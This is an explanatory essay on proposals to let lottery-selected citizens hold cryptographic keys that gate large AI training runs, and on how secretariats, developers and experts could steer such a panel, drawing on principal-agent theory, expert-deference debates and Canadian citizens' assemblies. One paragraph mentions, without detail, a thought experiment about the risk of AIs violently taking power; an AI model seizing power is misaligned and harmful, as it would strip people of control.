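# Would citizen keyholders over AI training runs depend on the people who brief them?

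## What citizen keyholders would decide and who would brief them

Multiparty control of AI training is a proposed safeguard in which the chips for a large training run would start only after several people or institutions, called keyholders, had signed for it with cryptographic keys. A training run is the computation, often weeks or months long, that produces an AI model. Published proposals mostly give the keys to states, regulators or auditors. Some keys could also go to ordinary citizens, chosen by lottery much as jurors are, who would study each proposed run and vote on whether to sign.

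Those citizens would know almost nothing about a run when its papers reached them. They would learn about it from the officials who prepared the papers and the specialists who answered their questions, who would in turn get information from the company that wanted to train the model. The people briefing the panel could therefore settle the outcome even though the panel held the keys. Nobody has set up a panel of this kind, so there is no direct evidence on whether that would happen. The nearest evidence comes from juries and from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected citizens hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Researchers call randomly selected groups that deliberate "mini-publics".

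### Why a training run can be gated

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is easier to control than a developer's other inputs, such as data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are physical objects, which a supplier or a government can withhold. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. Regulators can also measure how much computation a run uses. A few firms dominate the key steps in making the chips. The paper estimates that data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so controls on them would leave ordinary computing alone.

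The reason to act before training is that developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says this is why governments use the amount of compute as a rough stand-in for risk. Sastry and colleagues would keep such advance controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

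Governments have so far not required developers to get signed approval before starting a training run. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above a computing threshold until it was revoked in January 2025.

Some training runs would also bypass a gate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips already in circulation will stay in use through a long transition, whatever features new chips have. Some specialised models need little compute and may still be dangerous. Developers are also learning to spread training across distant sites. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. That is small by frontier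 standards, but it weakens the assumption that a big run must take place in one visible building.

### How the signatures would work

Sastry and colleagues describe multiparty control as distributing control over a metaphorical "start switch". They call the proposal speculative and think that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. Combined with Belfield's account of what a regulator might ask for, the procedure would run roughly like this:

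1. A developer proposes a run and states how much compute it will use.
2. Someone assembles a file. Belfield suggests a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe (a "safety case", of the kind nuclear operators already write), with evidence of expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing.
3. The keyholders read the file and vote. Each one who approves signs the run with a private key, a secret number that produces a signature others cannot forge.
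4. The chips check the signatures. If enough valid ones are present, the run starts; otherwise the chips stay idle.

In the version that Sastry and colleagues describe, every party must sign. The alternative is a threshold, where any *k* of *n* keyholders suffice. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare the two for a related scheme in which states sign changes to the rules that AI chips enforce. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because under a threshold the others could combine against them. But a veto lets the most risk-tolerant state set the limit, since no new restriction passes without its signature. For training runs, unanimity would instead let the most cautious keyholder decide, since a single refusal leaves the chips idle. Under a threshold, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block a run.

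Cryptography can make the vote count trustworthy, but it does little to make the reasons behind the votes reliable. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a signed compute licence for AI agents already in use, which specifies the model, a compute budget, a time window and a policy. Hardware can attest that the agent kept to the budget but not that it did no harm, so the design leaves that finding to an audit or a court-like process. Keyholders for a training run would face a worse version of this gap, because the model would not exist yet and they would have to rely on the file to judge its dangers.

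Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated multiparty control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four levels of readiness. No prototype exists, and Ansari lists open questions about who manages the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, who selects the signatories and how much delay the approvals would add. Some of the components are closer to deployment. Remote licensing of chips is rated "near-term", the second-highest level, where it builds on security features that chipmakers already sell, though a version that could withstand a hostile state still needs research. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design in which the rules on a chip change only when enough pre-specified stakeholders authorise the change.

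Sastry and colleagues also give arguments for and against building such a switch. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that more than one authorised person must help to open. Sharing the switch makes it harder for a lone actor to do something with enormous consequences for everyone else. But it also gives great power to each party with a veto, and they note that well-meant vetoes have blocked desirable progress in other fields. They add that vote-holders must know the relevant features of a run to make an informed decision, but some of those features are commercially or personally sensitive, which limits what anyone may show them.

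### Citizens as keyholders

Sastry and colleagues suggest that government regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the keys when the system is used within one country. All of these would have technical staff. Giving keys to randomly chosen citizens would go further, and no such panel exists.

The licence designed by Chandra and colleagues is probably the closest published proposal to citizen keyholders over training runs. Affected people decide whether an AI agent keeps running, and a threshold of their representatives could hold the signing key. But the design covers deployed agents whose effects are reversible, and it excludes the catastrophic or irreversible harm that a gate on training is meant to prevent.

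Most people who want citizens involved in governing AI would give them a different job from holding keys. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a plan by the non-profit One Project for a global assembly on AI, has citizens set goals and red lines, which an expert body turns into enforceable standards. The assembly does not approve individual classified operations. A forum post, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, argues for a similar split on the grounds that assemblies are well suited to saying how much risk a society will bear and reviewing afterwards whether institutions behaved properly, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and information that may be dangerous to share.

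Approving a training run means judging both how much risk is acceptable and how much risk the run carries. Citizens can judge the first about as well as anyone, but the second is closer to diagnosis. A keyholder who signs makes both judgments at once, and will have based the second mostly on the briefing.

A citizen key would also give citizens' decisions unusual force. The Democracy Levels framework, summarised in the Civic Tech Field Guide, ranks arrangements from L0, where an authority decides alone, to L5, where democratic processes govern the whole system. At L1 citizens inform a decision, at L2 they produce a complete decision that the authority can still veto, and at L3 their decision is binding. A key that chips enforce belongs at L3 or above. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) puts the release of a new model at L2 in an illustration of how levels might differ between decisions.

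### A panel of nine

Suppose nine citizens, chosen by lottery, form a panel that decides whether a training run can go ahead. Each holds one key, and the run needs five signatures. A permanent secretariat writes the panel's file from documents supplied by the developer, and the panel has ten days after receiving it to decide. A regulator might well hold a key too, but in this example the panel's vote alone decides. The numbers are illustrative.

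Five refusals stop a run, and an absence has the same effect as a refusal. If two members fall ill, five of the other seven must sign. If the tenth day ends with four signatures, the chips stay idle. Aarne and Petrie worry about this sort of deadlock in their own scheme, where chips lock down once an approval lapses. They suggest letting some fraction of the signatories extend the old approval, but a new training run has no old approval to extend.

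The caseload would be uneven but not small. Belfield (2024) thought that governance could focus on five to ten large companies, and that developers carried out frontier runs only once or twice a year. If those figures are right, the panel would review 5 to 20 runs a year, which would take 50 to 200 days if it reviewed them one after another. The number could easily rise, because the compute needed for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and a fixed threshold would therefore catch more runs each year. Few people could leave their jobs for that long, so membership would presumably rotate while the secretariat stayed. Within a couple of years, the secretariat's staff would have seen more runs than any citizen on the panel ever would.

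The secretariat is the panel's permanent staff. It drafts the question, chooses what goes into the file and in what order, and sets the timetable for the ten days. If the developer sends 2,000 pages and the panel reads 60, the secretariat chooses those 60 pages.

The developer controls the source material for the briefings. It produces the original safety case, capability forecasts and security details, and on some points nobody else has information to check them against. It also chooses when to apply and wants the training run approved.

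Expert witnesses are specialists who inform the panel and answer its questions. They control how the panel understands technical claims, for example whether it sees a forecast as solid or shaky, or a missing test as routine or alarming. In the example, the secretariat also invites these witnesses. A facilitator, who has no vote, runs the discussions and decides who speaks next, when a topic has had enough time and when the group is ready to sign.

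Counsel would be a lawyer or technical adviser who tells the panel that it may ask for the missing pages, call another witness or refuse outright. The usefulness of this advice depends on whom the adviser works for. The nine citizens begin with no counsel of their own, so the secretariat tells them what powers they have.

Real proposals for lay bodies on AI do not always keep these roles apart. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative members who would choose among "constitutions", written sets of principles for AI models. Members would first get a three-month briefing based on materials compiled by experts in government and industry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would probably play a central part in vetting the materials. Three months is far longer than ten days, but the industry would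 help write the briefing for a council that chooses principles for the industry's own models.

### Dependence and deference

A panel's relationship with its briefers can go wrong through dependence or deference. A panel depends on an adviser when it has no practical way to learn the relevant facts except through that adviser. It defers to an adviser when it adopts a conclusion because the adviser holds it, whether or not the panel has weighed the reasons.

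Suppose the file describes the developer's protection against theft of the model as adequate. One member has no way to check this. She reads the secretariat's reasons, finds that they rest on a test the developer ran on itself, and refuses to sign. She has not deferred to the secretariat, although she depends on it for every fact she has. Another member has a sister who works in computer security and could explain the test to him, if the rules allow it. He signs without asking her because the secretariat recommends signing, so he has deferred on a point where he didn't have to depend on the secretariat.

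Deference can be reasonable. People defer to doctors and structural engineers, and a panel that insisted on working everything out for itself in ten days would probably do worse. But if all nine keyholders defer to the same source, the panel loses the accuracy it could gain from combining separate judgments. Suppose each member, working from separate evidence, would judge a run correctly 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the nine would be right about 73 percent of the time. If all nine instead adopt the recommendation of a secretariat that is right 60 percent of the time, the panel is no more accurate than the secretariat alone.

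Dependence on a briefing can do similar damage even when no keyholder defers to the briefers. Nine people who reason carefully from the same 60 pages will tend to make the same mistake if the pages omit a relevant fact. A second source of facts would help them much more than it would help members who would sign whatever the secretariat recommended.

The voting record alone would not show which problem a panel had, if any. A panel that approves 20 runs out of 20 may be deferring, may lack facts that nobody put in the file, or may have received 20 sound proposals.

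## How a panel can hold the key without making the decision

A voting record may not show who made a decision, because one person can hold the right to decide while another controls the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right "formal authority" and the control "real authority", and they model how the two become separated. They had companies in mind, where top executives often approve whatever their divisions send up. The model fits a citizen panel and its secretariat fairly well, but its treatment of refusal suits companies better than training runs.

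### An adviser who knows more than the panel

In the model, a principal with formal authority employs an agent to find out which of several projects is worth carrying out. Here the panel is the principal and the secretariat is the agent. The projects are the ways a training run could go ahead, for example as proposed or with extra tests. Refusing the run is the same as choosing no project.

At the start, neither the panel nor the secretariat can tell the options apart. The panel then learns everything relevant with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The secretariat does the same with probability *e*. Each side can raise its probability by working harder, but the effort required rises steeply as the probability approaches 1.

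If the panel becomes informed, it picks the option it prefers, whatever the secretariat recommends. If only the secretariat becomes informed, it recommends the option it prefers and the panel accepts, because choosing without information would probably turn out worse. If neither becomes informed, nothing goes ahead. The secretariat therefore gets its choice in (1 − *E*)*e* of cases.

Suppose the panel has a 10 percent chance of becoming informed and the secretariat has a 90 percent chance. The secretariat's choice prevails when it is informed and the panel is not, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases, although the panel could have overruled it in every one. If the panel studies hard enough to raise its chance to 50 percent, the share falls to 45 percent.

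The 45 percent figure assumes that the secretariat works as hard as before. Aghion and Tirole expect it to work less, because an agent has less reason to investigate when its recommendation is less likely to count. For example, if the cost of the secretariat's effort rises with the square of *e*, and its best choice of *e* is 0.9 when *E* is 0.1, then its best choice falls to 0.5 when *E* rises to 0.5.

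| *E* | *e* | Panel makes its own choice | Secretariat's choice prevails | Nobody is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Real staff also work for a salary and out of professional pride, so an actual panel might land somewhere between the last two rows.

If the panel and the secretariat want nearly the same thing, the panel loses little when the secretariat holds real authority. Aghion and Tirole measure this closeness with α, the average share of its best possible result that the principal (here, the panel) gets when the agent's (the secretariat's) preferred option goes ahead. If the best result counts as 1, the panel can expect *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α, before deducting anything for its own effort.

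With *E* at 0.1 and *e* at 0.9, a panel expects 0.83 if its secretariat's α is 0.9, and 0.34 if α is 0.3. If the panel raises *E* to 0.5 and the secretariat responds by lowering *e* to 0.5, the panel with the unlike-minded secretariat rises from 0.34 to about 0.58, while the one with the like-minded secretariat falls from 0.83 to about 0.73 despite doing more work. Following the secretariat therefore serves a panel well when the secretariat is well informed and wants much the same outcome.

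### Workload, deadlines and nine readers

The panel in the model studies until further effort is no longer worthwhile. The benefit of a higher *E* is proportional to 1 − α*e*, which is 0.19 for the like-minded secretariat above and 0.73 for the other one. A panel that trusts its staff will therefore read less, which is reasonable. But the model assumes that the panel knows α. Real citizens would have to guess it, and they would scrutinize staff who only seemed to share their aims as lightly as staff who did.

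A heavier workload also lowers *E*. Suppose a panel could reach an *E* of 0.4 if it reviewed five runs a year. If it spread the same effort over 20 runs, *E* would fall to 0.1 for each, and with *e* at 0.9 the secretariat's share would rise from 54 to 81 percent. Aghion and Tirole show that a company can gain from overloading its managers, because managers with no time to interfere leave subordinates free to take initiative. A body that exists to stop dangerous training runs has much less to gain from this.

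Short deadlines have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they only get involved once it arrives. The nine citizens, who would first see the file with ten days to go, are in much the same position. An agent that expects the principal to dislike its proposal can even gain by submitting it late. Starting the ten days when the panel receives the file, as in the example, removes this particular advantage, while a fixed calendar date would leave it in place.

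Having nine members helps less than it might seem. If each had a separate 5 percent chance of spotting a serious flaw, the chance that at least one did would be 37 percent, but that member would still have to persuade four colleagues to refuse with her. Each member also has to do her own reading while sharing the benefit with everyone else, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. In the model, if the burden of effort rises with the square of the effort, this free-riding outweighs the benefit of having more people check, and adding principals (here, panel members) reduces their control. The result reverses if effort becomes very burdensome beyond a certain point, since then nobody can do much alone.

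### The power to refuse

In the basic model, it makes sense to approve what an agent recommends because even a project the principal wouldn't have chosen is at least as good as no project. A bad training run could be far worse than no run. Suppose a bad run would do 20 times as much harm as a good run would do good. An uninformed panel should sign only if it thinks the recommendation is right more than 20 times out of 21, or about 95 percent of the time. A cautious panel that knew little would refuse, so (1 − *E*)*e* would overstate the secretariat's real authority to get runs approved.

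Aghion and Tirole consider this case in a footnote. If the principal can verify what the agent discloses, she can withhold approval until the agent has ruled out the harmful project. So even an ignorant panel could use its key to extract information. This works only with what they call hard information, which the other side can check without effort or expense once it receives it. A statement that the developer's security is adequate is soft information if it rests on the developer's own test. A panel that refused every run with a soft claim in its file would probably approve very few runs.

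The panel's power to refuse may also make the developer less forthcoming. In the model, an agent under someone else's authority volunteers information that helps the principal investigate only if β exceeds *e*, where β is the share of its best result that the agent keeps when the principal's preferred option goes ahead. If *e* is 0.9, the agent must keep more than 90 percent. A developer would find that condition hard to meet, because it knows its own run very well and may lose a great deal if the panel refuses. Voluntary disclosure is therefore a weak basis for the panel's file.

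### Why nine signatures may protect little better than one

A five-signature threshold is supposed to protect against individual mistakes. Suppose a proposed run is bad, and each of the nine members has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving it, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of them approve is C(9, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(9 − *k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from nine. Adding this up for *k* from five to nine gives about a 2 percent chance that the panel approves the run.

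Now suppose all nine read the same briefing, and 10 percent of the time it misleads everyone into approving. The rest of the time they make independent mistakes as before. The chance of wrongly approving the run becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 12 percent.

Each member in the second case is wrong 28 percent of the time, but this higher error rate explains little of the increase in wrong approvals. Holding it at 20 percent lowers the chance of a wrong approval only to about 10 percent. Raising the threshold to seven signatures would cut that chance to about 0.03 percent if errors were independent. With the shared briefing, it would stay at about 10 percent, and even requiring unanimity would not bring it below 10 percent.

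These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how often a briefing would mislead a panel. A briefing could also do damage without misleading every member. If a misleading briefing gave each member a 60 percent chance of approving, and members otherwise erred independently, the overall chance of a wrong approval would still be about 9 percent. The calculation covers only wrong approvals, but an alarmist briefing could block a sound run in the same way.

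Discussion would break the independence assumption even if every member had separate briefing papers. Spada and Peixoto (2025) point out in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* that participants' views stop being independent as soon as they interact. A member who notices a gap can tell the rest, a benefit the calculation leaves out, but discussion can also spread a mistake.

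Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that when X believes a claim and Y agrees, Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's blind followers fail this test, however many there are. So does someone who agrees with X only 40 percent of the time, if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

A keyholder can pass Goldman's test by having her own source of facts, or by reading the secretariat's reasons critically enough to catch some of the errors in them. A panel with a single file can still do the second, but it won't discover a fact that the secretariat left out unless the file contains some hint of the omission.

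### When deference is reasonable

Laypeople often have to rely on experts, and the philosopher John Hardwig called this reliance necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, arguing that someone who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking the expert has good ones. He considers a layperson facing two experts who contradict each other and finds five kinds of evidence that might help her choose between them.

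A panel member can watch two experts argue. If one keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer to his own, that is some sign of greater expertise, even if she can't judge the points themselves. But quick, smooth answers may only show good coaching. She can also ask how many other experts agree with each side, or look at the two experts' credentials and what their peers think of them. Experts in one field often learn from the same few people, though, so these checks may not give her independent evidence.

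Interests are easier for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues reviewed published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for studies sponsored by drug companies. A keyholder could ask every witness to disclose who pays them. This won't expose a bias that a whole field shares, such as when research communities exaggerate their evidence to win funding, which Goldman also mentions.

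Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson in 2000 couldn't have said whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right presumably knows something. Goldman admits that a juror in a civil trial has no chance to look up a witness's past predictions. A permanent secretariat could keep these records for a panel, but it would then also be keeping the record on its own advice.

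Track records would work better for some claims about training runs than for others. Once a model exists, the panel can check a forecast of how well it would write code. Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to score. If each run carried a 5 percent chance of serious harm, a witness who called every run harmless would still have about a 36 percent chance of a perfect record after 20 runs. The panel would also never find out whether the runs it refused were dangerous.

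In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and cites evidence that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. If that holds for forecasts about new AI models, the panel gains little by picking the better expert. The argument is less convincing for settled technical questions, such as whether a developer encrypts its model.

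*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that laypeople can't settle an expert dispute by assessing the issue themselves, and argues that trying to work out whom to believe won't reliably lead them to a better-justified judgment either. Someone with no stake in the matter can then suspend judgment, but a keyholder can't quite do that, because an unsigned key counts towards blocking the run.

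Goldman's tests also work only if the citizens hear a disagreement. When a single secretariat chooses the papers and witnesses, the nine citizens may never hear a rival view unless someone arranges for competing advocates to appear.

### Dahl's case against expert guardians

If laypeople have such trouble judging experts, one answer is to let the experts decide. The political scientist Robert Dahl took nuclear weapons as the hardest test of that idea, since few subjects are as complex or as dangerous. In the lecture *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) examined "guardianship", the rule of a qualified elite, and argued that guardians would need moral judgment, technical knowledge and the will to pursue the common good.

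Specialists have no special claim to moral judgment, and Dahl suspected that their training might even dull it. Their technical knowledge is narrow and often rests on untested assumptions. He pointed to the American decision to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. Critics correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would get harder. Dahl also doubted that specialists with unchecked power would serve the common good, because he thought such power tends to corrupt whoever holds it.

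Dahl's most useful argument for keyholders is about risk. He compares two strategies for preventing nuclear war. The first has a good chance of preventing war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill virtually every American. The second has a much lower chance of preventing war, but a war would kill about a quarter of Americans. Experts can help estimate the probabilities, but their expertise can't settle which gamble to take, and Dahl adds that in practice even the probabilities are mostly guesses. A frontier training run may pose this kind of choice.

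In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund reaches a similar conclusion while granting that some people know better than others what should be done. He argues that this knowledge doesn't give them authority over anyone, and he calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

These arguments support giving citizens a key, but they don't show that citizens would control its use. Dahl was attacking a system in which the people give up power permanently, and he treated the abuse of delegated power as a separate problem. One of his own examples, the American president's formal authority to order a nuclear strike, shows how serious that problem can be. A locked case with the coded orders is supposed to stay close to the president, but according to the official who looked after it from the Johnson to the Carter administration, no president could open it. Only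 some aides, junior officers and the head of the White House Military Office knew the combination.

Dahl also proposed a body of ordinary citizens, the "minipopulus", which he introduced in 1970 and described more fully in 1989, according to Spada and Peixoto. Perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens would deliberate on one issue for about a year and then announce their choices. They could hold hearings and commission research, with help from a committee of specialists and an administrative staff. A separate minipopulus could set the agenda.

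Dahl's citizens would have briefers too, but they would have far more time than ten days, and other citizens could choose the questions they considered. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O'Flynn and Sood apply Dahl's five criteria for a democratic process to mini-publics. Two of them are an equal vote at the decisive stage and "enlightened understanding", meaning an adequate chance to find out which choice would serve one's interests. Giving each member one key secures an equal vote on the panel, but their understanding depends on the briefing. Control of the agenda is another of the five criteria, and it would lie largely with the secretariat.

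### Leaving the technical decisions to others

Citizens might depend less on their briefers if they decided fewer technical questions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, the August 2026 forum post, proposes that citizens handle questions of values and later review, while specialists handle technical diagnosis. Officials would handle emergencies within limits an assembly had set beforehand. The post's model for the work on values is France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while debating who should bear the burden.

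Citizens could set a ceiling on risk for training runs, have a technical body decide whether each run falls below it, and examine that body's record every year. Aghion and Tirole's model offers some support for this division. In it, a principal should generally keep the decisions she already knows a lot about, and citizens know more about the risks they would accept than about the security of a data centre. Setting the ceiling would also suit a much larger group than nine. If 60 percent of the public would accept a certain risk, a random panel of nine would still have a majority against it about 27 percent of the time.

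Aghion and Tirole describe a form of review in which the agent acts without approval and the principal steps in later if the results are bad enough to justify the effort. This works only while someone can still reverse the decision. If thieves have already copied a dangerous model, a review can establish who was at fault and improve the rules for the next run, but it can't get the model back.

The main objection to the proposal is that someone has to decide which questions are about values and which are about facts. Suppose the citizens allow a run only if its chance of causing mass casualties is below one in 10,000. One team of evaluators puts the chance at one in 50,000 and another puts it at one in 2,000. Choosing which estimate to use depends on how bad it would be to err in each direction, even though the choice looks technical. If the technical body makes that choice, it is deciding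 how much risk to take, even though the citizens set the limit. Dahl saw moral and factual judgments entangled in the same way in nuclear strategy.

Ryan, in *“Technocracy,” democracy ... and corruption and trust*, examines a 2017 scheme by Bruce Gilley that uses a policy's objective qualities to decide where it belongs in the conflict between technocracy and democracy. Somebody still has to judge what those qualities are. The citizens could keep that power, for instance by calling back any question that the technical body had labelled as factual. They would still depend on the staff to tell them about disputed questions, but they would need fewer facts from the staff than if they judged every run.

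Some people expect citizens to follow the experts even when citizens are given the whole question to decide. In the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), a forum post about legal freedoms for AI systems, one question was how 100 randomly chosen English speakers would trade faster AI progress against the risk of AIs violently taking power, after spending several months reading and talking to experts. The person who replied guessed that they would largely defer to expert opinion and let development continue at roughly its current pace, perhaps slightly slower and with more regulation.

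That is a guess about a thought experiment by one person, who also doubted that several months would be enough for most people to understand the issues. Nine citizens with ten days would have even less chance to form their own view. But experts on AI disagree, so a panel that wanted to defer to them would still have to choose which ones to follow. In the example, the secretariat would already have made much of that choice when it invited the witnesses.

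## How the secretariat sets the question and the options

Before the secretariat invites any witnesses, it has to settle what the panel will vote on. It drafts the question, lists the possible answers, and sets the order of business and the timetable. Somebody also has to decide what happens if the panel gives no answer in time. Lang (2008), in *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*, describes three ways control of an agenda can shape a result. Some problems never come up for discussion. Some courses of action are left off the list of choices, for example when citizens balancing a budget may cut spending but not raise taxes. And the procedure for combining people's views can produce a result that misrepresents what they want.

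### One decision or several

The secretariat can turn a unanimous refusal into an approval by dividing the question, even if no citizen changes their mind. Suppose each of the nine citizens finds one serious fault in a proposed run. Three think the developer's security is too weak, three distrust its forecast of what the model will be able to do, and three think the testing plan is poor. If the secretariat asks whether the run should go ahead, nobody signs. If it asks for separate votes on security, the forecast and the tests, each passes by six to three, and the run goes ahead if the rule is to approve any run that passes all three votes. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise when several judges vote on the parts of a case.

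Staged approval lets the panel authorize a training run in parts. The panel might approve the first tenth of the planned compute, review tests of the partly trained model, and then decide whether to release more. Its later votes would draw on evidence about the model itself as well as forecasts.

With four stages and ten days for each, the extra votes would increase the panel's review time from 50–200 days a year to 200–800. The chips would either stand idle during each review or keep training the model the panel was still judging. The pressure to approve would also grow, since the developer would have spent much of its budget by the third vote. And a clean result halfway through might be weak evidence about abilities that appear late in training.

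Someone also has to choose the checkpoints. If the secretariat put them where tests reveal little, three more votes would give the panel hardly any more control. Two stages might provide much of the benefit if the second vote came before the developer had spent much money on the run. The law could set that checkpoint at a fixed share of the compute and let the panel add another if the first tests were worrying.

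### Which answers the panel can give

A yes-or-no ballot doesn't let members make their approval conditional. Suppose three members would sign the run as proposed, three would sign only if an outside team tested the developer's security first, and three would refuse either way. On a yes-or-no ballot, the run gets three signatures if the middle group refuses and six if it signs anyway. If the ballot offers approval with an outside test, and the first group accepts that, the run gets six. A secretariat would therefore have a reason to offer the condition if it wanted the run to go ahead, and to omit it if it wanted the run stopped.

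With three options, the order of voting can matter too. Suppose the panel compares two options at a time and drops the loser. Three members prefer signing as proposed, then signing with conditions, then refusing. Another three prefer conditions, then refusal, then signing as proposed. The last three want to refuse, but they think the conditions are window dressing and would rather sign the original proposal than lend it false credibility. Every vote then splits six to three, and the order determines the result:

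| First vote | Winner | Opponent in second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As proposed or with conditions | As proposed | Refusal | Refusal |
| With conditions or refusal | With conditions | As proposed | As proposed |
| As proposed or refusal | Refusal | With conditions | With conditions |

Circular preferences like these are probably uncommon. If one option would beat each of the others head to head, it wins whatever the order of the votes. But the order can also influence people while they are still making up their minds, and it may have done so in one well-documented case.

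### The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia gave an assembly of 160 randomly selected citizens most of a year to decide whether the province needed a new voting system. Any system they proposed would go to a binding referendum. *But Is It for Real?* (Lang 2007) draws on 18 months of fieldwork, during which Lang attended all but one of the assembly's weekend meetings and interviewed about a third of its members.

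The staff of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform controlled most of the procedure. Two political scientists wrote and taught the curriculum, and graduate students led the small-group discussions. The chair ruled on procedure, and members could not appeal his rulings, according to the terms of reference in the assembly's *Technical Report*.

The members spent six weekends learning about voting systems and then held 50 public hearings. In the autumn, each small group named its three most important values and its least important one. The assembly chose its criteria from these values: local representation, proportionality and voter choice. Every group had put strong majority government last, although it was the main argument for the existing system.

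Two alternatives met the criteria. Under the single transferable vote (STV), voters rank individual candidates in districts that each elect several representatives. Under the mixed-member proportional system (MMP), voters choose a local representative and a party, and seats filled from party lists make the overall result more proportional.

The staff worked out that members would have to make about five decisions to design an STV system for the province and 15 or 16 for an MMP system. They advised starting with STV because members would find it easier to feel successful. The *Technical Report*, the official account, says the assembly decided to begin with STV because it required fewer decisions. Both versions may be true, since members could have taken the staff's advice, but the official account doesn't mention that advice.

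Members designed their STV system in one weekend and were pleased with it. The next weekend they worked on an MMP system, but its parts depend on one another, and members struggled to agree on any of them. Some met informally on the Saturday night and found a compromise on party lists, and by Sunday the assembly had an outline with several decisions unfinished. The staff suggested that members could complete it if they chose MMP. At the following session, members compared the finished STV system with the unfinished MMP one and chose STV by 123 votes to 31. The next day they voted 146 to 7 to recommend STV to the province.

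The staff's ruling on the size of the legislature may have mattered as much as the order of work. The written mandate did not say whether the assembly could recommend more than the existing 79 seats, and the staff advised members that it could not. MMP sets some seats aside for party lists, so local districts would have had to grow if the total stayed fixed. The province's two largest districts already covered more than 160,000 square kilometres each. A few members kept pointing out that the mandate contained no such limit, but the staff did not reopen the matter. Several members later told Lang that the ruling had probably favoured STV. She attributes the ruling to the narrow mandate and the staff's control of procedure, not to a political plan.

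### How much the staff changed the result

The order of the votes can't explain the outcome in British Columbia, because STV beat both MMP and the existing system by wide margins. Designing STV first could have mattered only by changing what members wanted. For MMP to win, 47 of the 123 members who chose STV would have had to choose MMP instead. A good weekend designing STV and a bad one designing MMP could have swayed some of them, but 47 is a lot of members to sway that way.

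Members also had reasons of their own to prefer STV. Many thought parties had too much power, and MMP would have let parties keep control over who stood for election. Several expert panels in Canada had favoured MMP, and organised groups promoted it at the hearings, so members were not simply adopting the usual expert view. The staff could still have influenced them, but declined to give opinions on voting systems even when members asked.

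Members could also push back. On the first weekend, some objected to the discussion questions the staff had set, and they felt that nobody forced such questions on them afterwards. A lecture had presented stable one-party government as the greatest virtue of the existing system. Members replied that this stability let a government ignore voters between elections. Several facilitators dismissed the point as "semantic", but it helps explain why every group later ranked strong majority government last.

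Lang judged the assembly "sufficiently independent" to make an authentic decision, but counted the staff's control over important procedural questions as a limitation. Her fieldwork is good evidence of how members reasoned, but it can't show what they would have chosen if they had designed MMP first or been free to add seats.

Ontario offers a rough comparison. *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* describes how 103 citizens there considered the same subject in 2006 and 2007. It is an insider's account, because its author, Rose, was the assembly's academic director. When the members chose which alternatives to develop, MMP came first and STV was a distant second. They then made 15 design decisions for MMP, compared with six for STV, and recommended MMP. So a long list of decisions does not always stop members from choosing an option they want. The two provinces differ in too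 many ways to isolate the effect of order, but a panel could easily copy Ontario in letting members rank the options before anyone starts work on them.

The nine citizens would probably be easier to steer than either assembly. They have ten days instead of most of a year, and the developer would already have planned one of their options in detail. A smaller run, or one with extra tests, would be only an outline unless the secretariat asked somebody to design it. Without that design, the panel would face the same kind of comparison as the members in British Columbia, who had one finished system and one outline.

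British Columbia's small groups also show how a reporting format can hide disagreement. Staff asked the groups to report their top three preferences, and Lang found that minority views dropped out. Members noticed, and in the second session of the autumn they ended group reports so that individuals could speak in the full assembly. By then the reports had produced the three criteria, though the full assembly later confirmed them.

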